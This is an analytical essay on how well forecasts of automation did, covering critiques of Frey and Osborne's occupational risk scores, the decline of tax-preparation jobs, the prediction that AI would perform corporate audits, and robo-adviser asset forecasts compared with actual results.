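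Other specialists judged fewer of the 70 occupations to be at risk. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics experts about the same list. The median AI researcher classed 33 as at risk and the median roboticist 29. The median among readers of a news website was 37, the same number as in the Oxford paper. The counts are not strictly comparable, because Walsh asked about the next two decades and the Oxford experts had considered the equipment of the day. But the longer period should have raised the specialists' counts, which makes their lower numbers more striking.

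Coelli and Borland also found that the classifier gave higher scores to occupations that need a lot of dexterity, even though the theory behind it treats dexterity as an obstacle to automation. Roofers scored 0.90 and restaurant cooks 0.96. They traced the problem to the labels that experts had assigned by hand, which bore no clear relation to dexterity. For example, the experts had marked sheet metal workers and sewing machine operators as automatable.

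Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), two computer scientists at ETH Zurich, tried to work out which tasks lay behind each of Frey and Osborne's scores. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* gave every task a probability of automation, so that related tasks had similar values and the average for each job matched its original score. For judges, this put "write decisions on cases" at 100 percent and "research legal issues and write opinions" at zero, a contradiction that their own method may have caused. They also estimated each job's probability from related tasks in other occupations. This gave managers of pay and benefits 9 percent, compared with Frey and Osborne's 96 percent. After reading the task list, they preferred their own figure.

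The share of jobs counted as high-risk depends heavily on the cutoff. Coelli and Borland, who left out the self-employed, found that 48 percent of jobs were in occupations that scored at least 0.7. The share is 64 percent with a cutoff of 0.5 and 31 percent with a cutoff of 0.9. They also doubted Frey and Osborne's prediction that automation would come in two waves. About half of the labels were 1s, and this kind of model tends to push scores towards 0 or 1. The gap in the middle of the score range, which Frey and Osborne interpreted as a future slowdown, is therefore probably a product of the method.

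Another objection is that no list of tasks can capture how technology changes a job. Evans asks whether anyone rating occupations in 2005 for their exposure to smartphones would have included taxi drivers. Frey and Osborne did label taxi drivers automatable, because of driverless cars. But Uber, which connects passengers with human drivers, transformed the trade first, and their paper mentions it only in a footnote about resistance to new technology.

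### Why other studies found 9 or 14 percent

Researchers at Mannheim later estimated that only 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk, and the OECD put the figure at 14 percent across its member countries. Both studies combined the Oxford labels with a survey of individual workers, because people with the same job title often do different work.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that the work of a cashier or a truck driver hardly varies from one company to another, and that where it does, employers can simplify it to suit a machine. Farm work once differed with the soil and the weather, but in rich countries almost every farm ended up with a tractor. They also pointed out that the Mannheim model used workers' sex, education and income to predict automation, so it would rate a female taxi driver with a doctorate as less likely to lose her job to self-driving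 cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. This objection is strong because the car would replace either of them just as easily.

Frey and Osborne's defence of their own model was less convincing. They argued that it reproduced hidden labels more accurately than the OECD's model, but a model can accurately reproduce labels that are wrong. They also praised the classifier for disagreeing with the experts about waiters, to whom it gave an automation probability of 0.94, and said the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had proved it right. One chain shows that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but it is not much evidence that most diners want such a restaurant.

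*The Future of Employment Revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021) suggests that differences between workers were not the main reason for the gap between 47 percent and 9 percent, and that a large part of it may come from a technical choice. Stephany and Lorenz asked 35 Austrian experts about Austria's 100 most common occupations. A model based on yes-or-no labels put far more jobs at risk than one based on the share of experts who said yes. If 80 percent of the experts think a job will change, the yes-or-no model uses a value of 1, and similar jobs get scores near 1. The other model uses 0.8, so similar jobs can easily fall below 0.7.

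### Did the scores predict employment?

Employment should have grown more slowly in high-scoring occupations if automation was an important influence on jobs and Frey and Osborne had ranked occupations correctly. Coelli and Borland tested this with official employment figures for 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving more weight to larger occupations.

On its own, a higher score predicted weaker growth. The fitted line falls from 13.0 percent growth at a score of 0 to 6.4 percent at a score of 1. But the score explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth, and high-risk occupations still grew by about 7 percent on average. One of them, personal care aides, had a score of 0.74 and nearly doubled, from 1.14 million workers to over 2 million.

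Coelli and Borland then compared the score with an older and simpler method. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into four groups, according to whether it was routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. Another version gives each occupation an index of how routine its tasks are. The table shows how much of the growth gap remains after the regression accounts for these measures. The p-value is the chance of finding a gap at least this large if the score had no real relation to growth.

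| Included in the regression | Growth gap between scores of 1 and 0 (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | −6.6 | 0.006 |
| Score and the four groups | −2.7 | 0.345 |
| Score and the routine-task index | −1.6 | 0.704 |

The four groups alone explained 8.2 percent of the variation, and adding the score raised this to only 8.4 percent. Employment in routine cognitive work, such as clerical and sales jobs, grew by about 1 percent, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. The score overlaps heavily with these groups, with 81 percent of routine cognitive jobs rated high risk, compared with 12 percent of non-routine cognitive jobs. An employer or student in 2013 would have learned about as much by asking whether a job was routine office work as by checking its score.

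The result does not prove that the scores were useless. With the four groups included, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −8 to +3 points, so a sizeable effect remains possible. Five years is also a small part of a period that could last until 2033. Coelli and Borland repeated the analysis for 2010 to 2018 and found similar results.

*Oops*, a 2022 post by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a cruder check over a longer period. It found a correlation of 0.26 between the risk score and job loss, which corresponds to about 7 percent of the variation. Coelli and Borland's figures imply a lower correlation of about 0.15. The difference may come from ITIF's weighting, which the post does not describe. ITIF also reported that the number of insurance underwriters grew by 16.4 percent from 2013 to the end of 2021,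 while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest risk score, fell by 8.9 percent.

The post wrongly says the paper estimated that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of jobs. It also names underwriters as the occupation at highest risk, but the appendix ranks telemarketers highest. The post cites the 16 million jobs that the US economy had added since 2013, which would contradict a forecast of mass unemployment but not one of technical feasibility. Neither audit examined the paper's claim that computers would become able to do the work.

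### What the authors said later

In their 2018 article, Osborne and Frey wrote that "our study wasn't even a prediction". They called it an estimate of how exposed jobs were to recent technology, with no timetable. That is a fair description of most of the 2013 paper, but the paper also has a passage about a rough timeline. Two years after that article, Frey told Williams that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", and complained that people had confused jobs at risk with jobs that would disappear.

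Frey and Osborne returned to the question in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*. The university's announcement, *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (Frey, 2023), summarises the paper's argument. AI might replace people in many remote tasks and in largely transactional relationships. Long-standing relationships that depend on meeting in person would remain human. Because language models produce false information, most firms would keep a person to check their output and hesitate to use them where mistakes have serious consequences.

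In 2013, Frey and Osborne treated persuasion, negotiation and originality as a lawyer's protection from automation, whether in a letter or in a courtroom. In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (2023), they accepted that a machine could now write persuasively, and they put more weight on physical presence. By that reasoning, a tax adviser who deals with clients only by email would be less safe than one who has known a family for twenty years.

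Frey and Osborne did not publish a new headline figure. Frey told Meyer (2023), in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*, that the obstacles would not last forever but still mattered. In their own article, he and Osborne expected the obstacles to persist "in the absence of major breakthroughs" because developers had already used much of the text on the internet, chips would probably improve more slowly from about 2025, and training took a lot of energy.

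AI has become far more capable since then despite these limits, and AI agents now carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step. But the forecast is hard to mark as wrong because it excluded breakthroughs, and any rapid advance could count as one.

### Language models and the reversed ranking

Frey and Osborne found in 2013 that well-paid and highly educated workers were the safest from automation. They expected computers to replace mainly low-skill and low-wage workers, and advised those workers to acquire creative and social skills. Estimates for language models are very different. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere, estimated that such models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of US workers. According to Benanav's article in the New Statesman, the occupations the study ranked as most exposed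 to language models included clergy, scientists, engineers and sociologists. Frey and Osborne had put the probability of automation at 0.0081 for clergy, 0.011 for mechanical engineers and 0.059 for sociologists.

Part of this reversal comes from researchers measuring different things. Frey and Osborne asked whether a computer could do every task in a job, while the OpenAI study estimated how many of the tasks a model could affect. A language model could help with most of a priest's sermons and letters but couldn't conduct a funeral, so an occupation can be near the bottom of the first ranking and near the top of the second.

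But the technology had also developed in a different order from the one the 2013 scores implied. Software could write a persuasive letter before robots could reliably lay carpet, a job that scored 0.87. There was already a hint of this in employment figures from before ChatGPT. Coelli and Borland found that from 2013 to 2018, jobs that needed the least dexterity and physical adaptability grew about 6 percentage points less than those in the middle. Frey and Osborne had argued that those physical skills protect jobs from automation, but their scores did not reflect this.

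## Tax software and audits by machine

Frey and Osborne gave tax preparers a score of 0.99, close to the top of their scale, and accountants 0.94. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that software was already threatening tax preparers. In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked technology executives and experts when AI would perform 30 percent of corporate audits.

In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel quotes two passages from the book. One says the leading tax program does "the jobs of hundreds of thousands of human tax preparers". In the other, only "tens of thousands" have their jobs and incomes threatened. Neither passage gives a date.

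### How tax software works

Tax programs are expert systems, like Susskind's Latent Damage System. In Undark's *Five Questions for Erik Brynjolfsson*, Brynjolfsson cited tax software as an example of software whose makers must know every step in advance. Income tax suits this method unusually well because legislators have already written the rules and the tax authority has put them into numbered forms. The program turns the lines of the form into questions, and each answer determines which question comes next.

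Take an invented tax system with a flat rate of 10 percent and a $2,000 credit for each child. The program asks whether a child lived with the filer. If the answer is no, it skips to deductions. If yes, it asks whether the child stayed for more than half the year, and then whether anyone else could claim the same child. It also adds up the filer's deductible expenses and compares them with a standard deduction that anyone may take instead. The rest is arithmetic:

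tax = 10% × (income − the larger deduction) − credits

A parent with an income of $60,000, a standard deduction of $15,000, expenses of $9,000 and one qualifying child owes 10 percent of $45,000, minus $2,000, which is $2,500.

Tax software does the sums correctly, but it relies on the filer for the facts. According to the IRS (2009), the US tax authority, returns prepared and filed electronically had an error rate below 1 percent, against about 20 percent for paper ones. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reports that among audited returns from 2006 to 2009, about 50 percent of self-prepared returns and about 60 percent of those by paid preparers contained errors. The two sets of figures must count different things, since a filer who forgets to mention cash tips can submit a return that adds up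 but is still wrong.

The higher rate for paid preparers doesn't prove that they are worse than software, since people with complicated finances are more likely to pay for help. But preparers also miss facts. When GAO investigators posed as customers at 19 tax offices in 2014, the refunds preparers calculated ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. Common errors included leaving out cash tips and claiming a credit for a child who did not qualify.

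### How many people still pay a preparer

The IRS publishes separate counts of electronic returns from tax professionals and from people who prepared their own. The table combines IRS figures for mid-May 2008 from IRS (2008), a later update from *For Individual and Business e-file, 2008 Is a Record Breaker* (2008), the full-year count for 2024 from *Calendar Year Projections of Individual Returns by Major Processing Categories* (2025), and the latest season from *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026).

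| Electronic returns received | From professionals (millions) | Self-prepared (millions) | Self-prepared share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, to 16 May | 60.0 | 26.4 | 30.5 |
| 2008, to 31 October | 63.0 | 26.9 | 30.0 |
| 2024, full year | 84.3 | 64.7 | 43.4 |
| 2025, to 9 May | 74.9 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| 2026, to 8 May | 75.3 | 65.7 | 46.6 |

The self-prepared share is higher in May than over a full year because professionals file most of the late returns. Between May 2008 and May 2026, the number of self-prepared electronic returns grew 2.5-fold, while the number filed by professionals grew by a quarter. Part of both increases came from people switching from paper. Electronic returns made up 60 percent of those received by mid-May 2008 and 97 percent by early May 2026.

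Counts that include paper returns show a smaller shift. The GAO (2008) reported that paid preparers completed 78 million returns in the 2006 season, or 61 percent. For fiscal year 2024, the GAO reported over 85 million. It described this as 57 percent of individual taxpayers, but the figure is 57 percent of that year's electronic returns. Preparers completed about 53 percent of all 159.3 million returns the IRS processed.

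Other estimates also show a decline, though they are not fully consistent, probably because they count different sets of returns. GAO's 2014 testimony *Paid Tax Return Preparers* put the share at 56 percent for tax year 2011, while the Tax Policy Center's *2023 Tax Season Takeaways* (2023) shows it falling from 62 percent in 2013 to 54 percent in 2023.

Preparers therefore lost share to self-preparation, but the market grew enough that they completed more returns than before. If they had kept their 61 percent, they would have completed about 97 million returns in 2024. The difference of 12 million from the actual number is a rough estimate of the work they lost to self-preparation. Software may not be the only cause, because a 2017 tax law raised the standard deduction. Fewer people then had to list their expenses, and by 2024 only about a tenth of returns did so.

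The shift to self-preparation has stalled. According to the IRS, online filers' share of electronic returns rose from 27.7 percent in 2006 to about 43 percent in 2022 and was about the same in 2024. The agency projects a share of 44 percent in 2028.

More than half of filers still went to a preparer, and price does not explain why. The Tax Policy Center reported that about half of self-prepared returns in 2023 were free, whereas a professional's advice can cost hundreds of dollars, according to Fortune. Tax software leaves the customer to gather the papers, understand the questions and take responsibility for the answers, and many people evidently prefer to pay someone else to do that.

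A language model could take over more of this work, since it can read the papers and explain the questions. Fortune's article, written when GPT-4o was current, found that the AI assistants inside tax programs were still fairly limited in scope and that ChatGPT often sent people back to those programs to file. Models have improved enormously since then, but by May 2026 self-prepared returns were up only 1.7 percent on the year before, and returns prepared by professionals were up 0.6 percent.

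### Jobs in tax preparation

Tax preparation offices hire for the season and cut 70 to 80 percent of their February jobs by July or August, so Handel gives two series for the industry, one for the February peak and one for the yearly average.

| Year | Jobs in February | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 162,999 | 75,198 |
| 2009 | 237,675 | 113,083 |
| 2014 | 189,882 | 100,985 |
| 2019 | 166,502 | 96,719 |

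From 2009 to 2019, the industry's February employment peak fell by 30 percent, or about 71,000 jobs, and its yearly average fell by 14 percent, or about 16,000. The timing fits the forecast well. The IRS reported that by late April 2009, self-prepared electronic returns were up 19 percent from the year before, while professionals' electronic returns had not grown. Industry employment started falling the next year.

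The forecast for tax preparers came closest to being right among the employment forecasts about professional advice. Software could prepare tax returns, tens of millions of people used it, and the tax preparation industry then lost nearly a third of its seasonal jobs. The numbers of lawyers, paralegals and accountants all grew after similar warnings. The number of loan officers fell, but the state of the mortgage market may explain that.

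The evidence that consumer software displaced tax preparers is still incomplete, because customers did not leave in large numbers. Paid preparers completed about 81 million returns for tax year 2011 and over 85 million in 2024. For the industry to lose jobs while the number of paid returns held up, either each worker must have completed more returns or clients must have moved to accountants' offices, which are classified separately in the statistics. If workers became faster, the likely reasons are professional tax software and electronic filing.

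Regulation may also have contributed. In 2011 the IRS introduced registration, competency tests and compulsory training for all paid preparers, but a court ruled in 2014 that it had no authority to regulate them this way. The rules could have discouraged some people from taking seasonal work during the years when employment fell fastest.

The decline in employment after 2009 mostly undid an earlier boom. February employment was still 2 percent higher in 2019 than in 2001, and average employment was 29 percent higher. The number of people whose main occupation is tax preparer recovered after 2018.

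### Why "hundreds of thousands" was too high

Handel objects that software could not have taken hundreds of thousands of tax preparers' jobs, because there were never even 100,000 dedicated tax preparers in the period he studied. (The bureau's count passed 100,000 in 2022.) The book's larger figure is therefore impossible if it refers only to that occupation.

But most people who prepare returns for money do not have that job title. The GAO reports that about 870,000 people had registered as paid preparers for 2025. Roughly two-thirds had no professional credential, and 210,000 were certified public accountants, many of whom spend most of the year on other work. "Hundreds of thousands" is at least conceivable for a group this large.

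A rough calculation suggests it is still too high. With 85 million returns among 870,000 people, the average preparer completes about 98 a year. At their old market share, preparers would have had another 12 million returns, enough for about 125,000 average preparers. At two hours a return, each of those preparers would have only five weeks of full-time work. Most of the 12 million returns are also growth that preparers missed rather than work they lost.

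Brynjolfsson and McAfee may instead have meant that it would take hundreds of thousands of people to do what the software does. That is true by the same arithmetic, since 64.7 million self-prepared electronic returns would require about 660,000 average preparers. But in 2006, 39 percent of filers already filed without a paid preparer, and many current software users would otherwise fill in the forms themselves. The book's smaller figure holds up much better, because tens of thousands of seasonal jobs did disappear after 2009, though from a mixture of causes.

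### The forecast about audits

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports the results of a survey that the forum's council on software and society launched in March 2015, when Brynjolfsson was its vice-chair. The 816 respondents were executives and experts in information and communications technology. They estimated when each of 21 "tipping points" would arrive, choosing from options that ranged from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or "never". The full wording of the one about auditors was "30% of corporate audits performed by AI".

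Of the respondents, 75.4 percent expected this by 2025 and 5.1 percent said it would never happen. The average date given was also 2025.

The respondents knew about software, but the survey wasn't designed to ensure that they knew about auditing. The report's page on this tipping point cites Frey and Osborne's 47 percent and describes IBM's Watson diagnosing lung cancer, but gives no example of a machine doing any part of an audit. The same respondents were too optimistic about other technologies. For instance, 78 percent expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of cars on American roads by 2025, and 82 percent expected an implantable mobile phone to be on sale by then.

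Taken literally, the forecast had failed by the end of 2025. An audit ends with a signed opinion, and according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, any accountant who files a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, must be a licensed certified public accountant. No AI system holds that licence, so AI performed no audit of a US-listed company from start to finish.

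The 75.4 percent is a share of respondents, like the figures in Pew's survey, not a probability. If it were treated as a probability, its Brier score would be 0.57, worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss. AI was still not performing whole audits for listed companies in 2026, so there are no grounds yet for saying the forecast was merely early.

### What auditors do, and what software does

In an external audit, accountants who do not work for a company check its accounts and report whether they contain material misstatements, meaning errors large enough to mislead an investor. Auditors now use software at almost every stage.

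| Stage | The auditor's task | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Decide where the accounts are most likely to be wrong | Flag unusual entries and sudden changes |
| Sampling | Choose transactions to check | Test every transaction against a rule |
| Evidence | Compare records with invoices, ask banks to confirm balances, count stock | Match records and extract terms from contracts |
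| Judgement | Decide whether the managers' estimates are reasonable, such as how many customers will never pay | Compare estimates with past results and draft an analysis |
| Opinion | Sign the report and answer for it | Draft the text |

The change is largest in sampling. Suppose a company has 200,000 invoices, of which 1 percent are wrong. An auditor who checks 60 at random will find at least one wrong invoice with a probability of

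1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

so more than half of such samples would contain no sign of the problem. Checking 300 invoices raises the probability to 95 percent. A program that compares all 200,000 with the matching orders and payments will find every mismatch, and it does not need anything a specialist in 2026 would call AI.

Audit software will not find a false invoice that matches a false order. To uncover one, an auditor may have to visit the warehouse, write to the supposed customer or notice that a manager's explanation makes no sense. A program that flags 4,000 unusual entries can also create work, because the auditor has to find out which ones matter.

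Regulators' findings suggest that audit firms adopted language models cautiously. Staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, reported in July 2024 that most firms they had spoken to used generative AI mainly for administration and research. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. It found that the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. Firms may have expanded their use of AI since then, as the models have become much more capable, but a firm that does not track a tool's contribution cannot easily tell what share of an audit it performed.

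### Can anyone measure 30 percent of audits?

The survey's wording allows at least three measures, and they give very different answers. Suppose the audit of the company with 200,000 invoices takes 1,000 hours, and a junior auditor used to spend 15 of those hours checking 60 invoices. The software now checks all 200,000.

A software company and a sceptical partner could make very different claims about how much of this work the machine does, and both be accurate, because the answer depends on the measure. The machine examines all of the invoices, which saves 1.5 percent of the hours in the audit, but it signs none of the opinions.

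The report describes AI replacing "a range of functions performed today by people", which goes well beyond assistance. "30 percent of audits" could also mean, more modestly, that auditors would use AI somewhere in 30 percent of their engagements. That forecast may well have come true by 2025, depending on whether a program that flags odd entries counts as AI.

A better question would have been about hours, for example whether auditors would spend 30 percent less time in 2025 than in 2015 on a company of the same size and complexity. Audit firms record their hours to set fees, but they seldom publish those records. American listed companies must publish the audit fees they pay, but fees also depend on wages, new accounting rules and the audit firm's profit margin.

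### Other reasons accounting is changing

Over the past few years, there have been both complaints of a shortage of accountants and reports of hiring cuts. Both could be true of different parts of the profession, and AI is only one of several possible causes.

The shortage of accountants predates ChatGPT. The number of accounting degrees awarded by American colleges began falling well before its release and was lower in the early 2020s than in the mid-2010s. Licensing makes the shortage worse for auditors. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a certified public accountant normally needs 150 semester hours of college courses, 30 more than the usual bachelor's degree, so many candidates pay for a fifth year of study. Some states have recently begun to accept extra work experience instead. Since employers can hire other accountants without the licence, people who can sign an audit may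 be scarce even while the total number of accountants grows.

The effects of sending work abroad are harder to separate from those of automation. Large firms send routine tax and audit work to their own centres in India and elsewhere. If an American office sends away 1,000 hours of work and still bills the client for it, the statistics may show the same output from fewer American hours, just as they would if software had done the work.

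So far the statistics don't clearly show machines raising output per hour or reducing employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2026) covers firms that sell accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services. With 2017 set at 100, their employment rose from 103.5 in 2021 to 115.0 in 2025. On the same scale, the Bureau's *Labor Productivity for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* (2025) shows their output per hour falling from 107.4 in 2021 to 101.5 in 2024. Output is hard to measure in a business that sells advice, so the fall may not be real. But if machines had taken over a large part of the work by 2024, output per hour should have risen and employment should have been under pressure. The productivity series ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover any effect of the models of 2025 and 2026.

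The accounting firm PwC cut about 1,500 American jobs in May 2025, saying that unusually few people were leaving the firm. That August, news outlets reported an internal plan to recruit about a third fewer entry-level staff in the United States by 2028, partly because of AI. A firm with too many staff because few people leave will recruit fewer graduates even without AI, so the size of the planned cut does not show how much of it AI caused.

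Such cuts would hardly change total employment at first. If new graduates make up a tenth of a firm's staff, recruiting a third fewer of them lowers its headcount by about 3 percent in the first year. Firms could also shrink the profession considerably without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. In its 2024–34 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 124,200 openings for accountants and auditors a year and 72,800 additional jobs over the whole decade, so about 94 percent of the openings would come from people retiring or changing occupation.

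## Robo-advisers and financial planners

A robo-adviser is an online service that chooses and manages an investment portfolio by algorithm. Choosing a basic portfolio looked much easier to automate than auditing a company, because the standard method for choosing one is mostly arithmetic. Around 2015, several consulting and research firms forecast how much money robo-advisers would hold by 2020. These are among the few forecasts about professional advice that include both a number and a date.

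Jon Stein founded Betterment in New York in 2008 and opened it to customers in 2010. Andy Rachleff and Daniel Carroll started Wealthfront in California, also in 2008, under the name kaChing. It began as a marketplace where investors could pick among managed portfolios, according to InvestmentNews. It became Wealthfront in 2010, according to Finovate, and says it launched its automated service in 2011. In March 2015 the research firm Forrester counted more than $4 billion in a handful of such start-ups, as AFP reported in *'Robo-advisor' growth hits Wall Street money managers* (2015). That spring two much larger companies, Charles Schwab and Vanguard, launched services of their own. Both gathered assets quickly, partly from existing customers' accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *Top 5 robo-advisers by AUM* (2016).

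### How the software manages a portfolio

A new customer first answers questions about age, savings, goals and feelings about losses. Morningstar (2025), a company that rates investment products, reviewed 16 American services and found no consensus on what to ask. The better questionnaires separate willingness to take risk from the ability to bear it, because someone who needs the money in two years can't afford a crash even if they would stay calm during one.

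The software then picks a mix of funds. The underlying theory goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz, who showed in 1952 how to weigh expected return against risk. In the simplest case, with one stock fund and one safe asset, the share of the money to put into stocks is

w = (expected stock return − safe return) ÷ (λ × σ²)

where σ measures how much stock returns vary from year to year and λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose stocks return 4 percentage points more than the safe asset on average, and σ is 16 percent. An investor with a λ of 2.6 should hold 0.04 ÷ (2.6 × 0.0256), or about 60 percent, in stocks. A more cautious investor with a λ of 3.9 should hold 40 percent.

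Most services sort customers into ready-made portfolios of cheap index funds instead of working out a separate portfolio for each person. Fidelity Go has eight risk levels and Wealthfront has 20. The funds also vary, with Fidelity Go using six stock and bond funds and Schwab more than 50, so two people who give the same answers to different services can end up with quite different portfolios.

After that, the software mostly maintains the portfolio. If a customer starts with $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and stocks rise by 30 percent, the portfolio is worth $118,000 and stocks make up 66 percent of it. Many services rebalance once a holding drifts about 5 percentage points from its target, so the program sells $7,200 of stocks and buys bonds to bring stocks back to 60 percent.

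A robo-adviser can also sell losing investments to cut tax, which the industry calls tax-loss harvesting. If a fund bought for $10,000 falls to $8,000, the program sells it and buys a similar but not "substantially identical" fund. The customer can then use the $2,000 loss to offset a gain elsewhere, which saves $300 that year at a tax rate of 15 percent. But if the replacement recovers to $10,000 and the customer sells it, the $300 comes due, so much of the benefit is a delay in paying the tax.

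None of these steps requires machine learning. Like tax software, a robo-adviser follows rules that its makers wrote, and it has no information about customers beyond what they enter.

### What the lower fee is worth

The median service in Morningstar's review charged 0.25 percent of assets a year, compared with about 1 percent for a traditional adviser. The table shows how each fee affects $100,000 over 20 years, assuming an annual return of 6 percent minus the fee, no tax and no further deposits.

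| Annual fee | Fee in the first year | Value after 20 years | Lost to the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $320,700 | – |
| 0.25% | about $250 | $305,900 | $14,800 |
| 1% | about $1,000 | $265,300 | $55,400 |

The human adviser costs the client about $40,600 more by the end. To justify that, the adviser has to add 0.75 percentage points a year, for example by saving tax or talking the client out of selling everything in a crash.

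The cost advantage of robo-advisers can disappear for small savers. Acorns, which invests people's spare change, charges at least $3 a month, or 2.5 percent a year on its estimated average account of $1,425. Schwab's basic service has no advisory fee but kept an average of 13 percent of customers' money in cash, which usually earns less than stocks and bonds. In 2022 Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to settle regulators' charges that it had misled customers about the effect of this cash.

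### The forecasts for 2020

The best-known forecast came from the consulting firm A.T. Kearney in June 2015. *Ai investment "advisors" to manage over $2 Trillion by 2020* (Regan, 2015) reported the firm's estimate that assets managed by robo-advisers would grow by 68 percent a year to about $2.2 trillion. Kearney used a narrow definition in the survey behind the forecast, describing an automated, low-cost service that worked "without you having to talk to a live person".

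Five months later the research firm Cerulli Associates forecast less than a quarter of that amount, even though it defined the market more broadly, including Schwab and Vanguard and allowing for human help (InvestmentNews, *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms*, 2015). Two global forecasts were even further apart. The low one came from the research firm MyPrivateBanking (FinanceFeeds, *Will robo-advisory firms survive sharing the market with big banks?*) and the high one from BI Intelligence (Kocianski, *THE ROBO-ADVISING REPORT*).

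| Forecaster | Assets in 2020 | Area | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.T. Kearney | $2.2 trillion | United States | Automated online advice, with no need to talk to anyone |
| Cerulli | $489 billion | United States | Algorithms choose a mix of index funds; human help allowed |
| MyPrivateBanking | $255 billion | World | Online portfolio management with minimal human intervention |
| BI Intelligence | About $8 trillion | World | Platforms that use algorithms to manage investments |

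The bank Citi estimated that robo-advisers could compete for a market of $1 trillion to $5 trillion over five to ten years. This was not a forecast of how much they would win.

Kearney's evidence for strong demand was weak. Only 20 percent of the 4,000 Americans it surveyed had heard of robo-advisers, according to InvestmentNews' *Most investors likely to use robo-advice* (2015), although the study's author said that awareness was high. After hearing a description, 14 percent were very or extremely likely to use one, and the largest group, 36 percent, were "somewhat likely".

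The firm also pointed to exchange-traded funds, the cheap index funds that robo-advisers mostly buy. Euromoney's *Fintech* reports that these funds grew from 0.2 to 4.9 percent of Americans' investable assets between 1999 and 2013. Kearney expected robo-advisers to grow from 0.5 to 5.6 percent in five years, about a third of the time the funds took to make a similar gain.

Kearney's biggest mistake was probably its starting figure. KPMG's *Robo advisors* (2016) reproduces Kearney's year-by-year forecast, which gives $0.3 trillion for 2016. At Kearney's growth rate of 68 percent a year, that implies about $180 billion for 2015. Cerulli counted $18.7 billion in November 2015, even though its definition was broader. Had Kearney applied the same growth rate to Cerulli's count, it would have forecast about $250 billion for 2020.

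Kearney also predicted that traditional advisers' annual revenue would be $1 billion lower in 2016, $3 billion lower in 2017, and $8 billion to $12 billion lower by 2020. The loss could reach $90 billion in a price war, which Uday Singh, a partner at the firm, thought was likely.

### Where the money went

In February 2020, The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* put American robo-advisers' assets at just over a tenth of the $2.2 trillion that Kearney had forecast. That is close to the $250 billion the forecast would have given with a better starting figure. InvestmentNews' *Top 5 largest robo-advisers by AUM* (2021) listed the biggest services at the end of that year.

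| Service | Assets, end of 2020 ($ billion) | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard Personal Advisor Services | 212.0 | Yes |
| Schwab | 57.9 | In the premium version |
| Betterment | 18.1 | In the premium version |
| Personal Capital | 16.5 | Yes |
| Wealthfront | 15.9 | No |

Vanguard and Schwab held 84 percent of the $320 billion total. Kearney's definition excludes Vanguard's service and Personal Capital, which leaves at most $92 billion, or 4 percent of the forecast. Counting smaller services would raise that a little. Betterment, the largest independent, grew by about 40 percent a year from late 2015, far short of 68 percent.

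Cerulli came much closer. The five services alone held two-thirds of the $489 billion it forecast, and it correctly expected large established firms to lead the growth. It later mistakenly lowered its forecast. InvestmentNews' *5 robo-advisers with the most client assets* (2017) gives the revised figure as about $385 billion by the end of 2021, but Morningstar put digital advice at some $740 billion in early 2022, according to ThinkAdvisor's *18 top robo advisors ranked from worst to best* (2023). The counts cover different services, so neither forecast can be scored precisely.

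For the same reason, MyPrivateBanking's worldwide forecast of $255 billion was too low if Vanguard's service counts as a robo-adviser, and may have been about right or too high if it doesn't. BI Intelligence's forecast of $8 trillion was far too high under any definition, because the five biggest American services together held 4 percent of that amount.

Robo-advisers then stopped gaining share. Their $740 billion in early 2022 was 2.4 percent of the American retail market. Morningstar's estimate for 2024, drawn from two outside sources, was $634 billion to $754 billion, or about 2 percent of a market that had grown. The Wealth Advisor quotes a figure of more than $1 trillion from Condor Capital, a wealth manager that tracks the industry. Even that is less than half of what Kearney expected by 2020, so it is not yet fair to say that its forecast was right but too early.

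Wealthfront did well as a business. It held $99.1 billion in June 2026, but only $54.3 billion of this was invested and the rest was cash (Wealthfront, 2026). In the quarter to April 2026, it earned 70 percent of its revenue from cash accounts and 29 percent from investment advice. The midpoint of the price range proposed for its December 2025 public offering valued the company at $2.4 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *Investing robo-advisor Wealthfront sets terms for $450 million IPO* (2025).

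### Closures, sales and hybrid services

Many other services did not last. Northwestern Mutual, an insurer, bought the start-up LearnVest in 2015 and shut it down three years later. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought FutureAdvisor, which Frey and Osborne had mentioned, and sold FutureAdvisor's consumer business in 2023. J.P. Morgan closed its robo-adviser in December 2023 because of weak demand, and Goldman Sachs sold its own to Betterment in April 2024.

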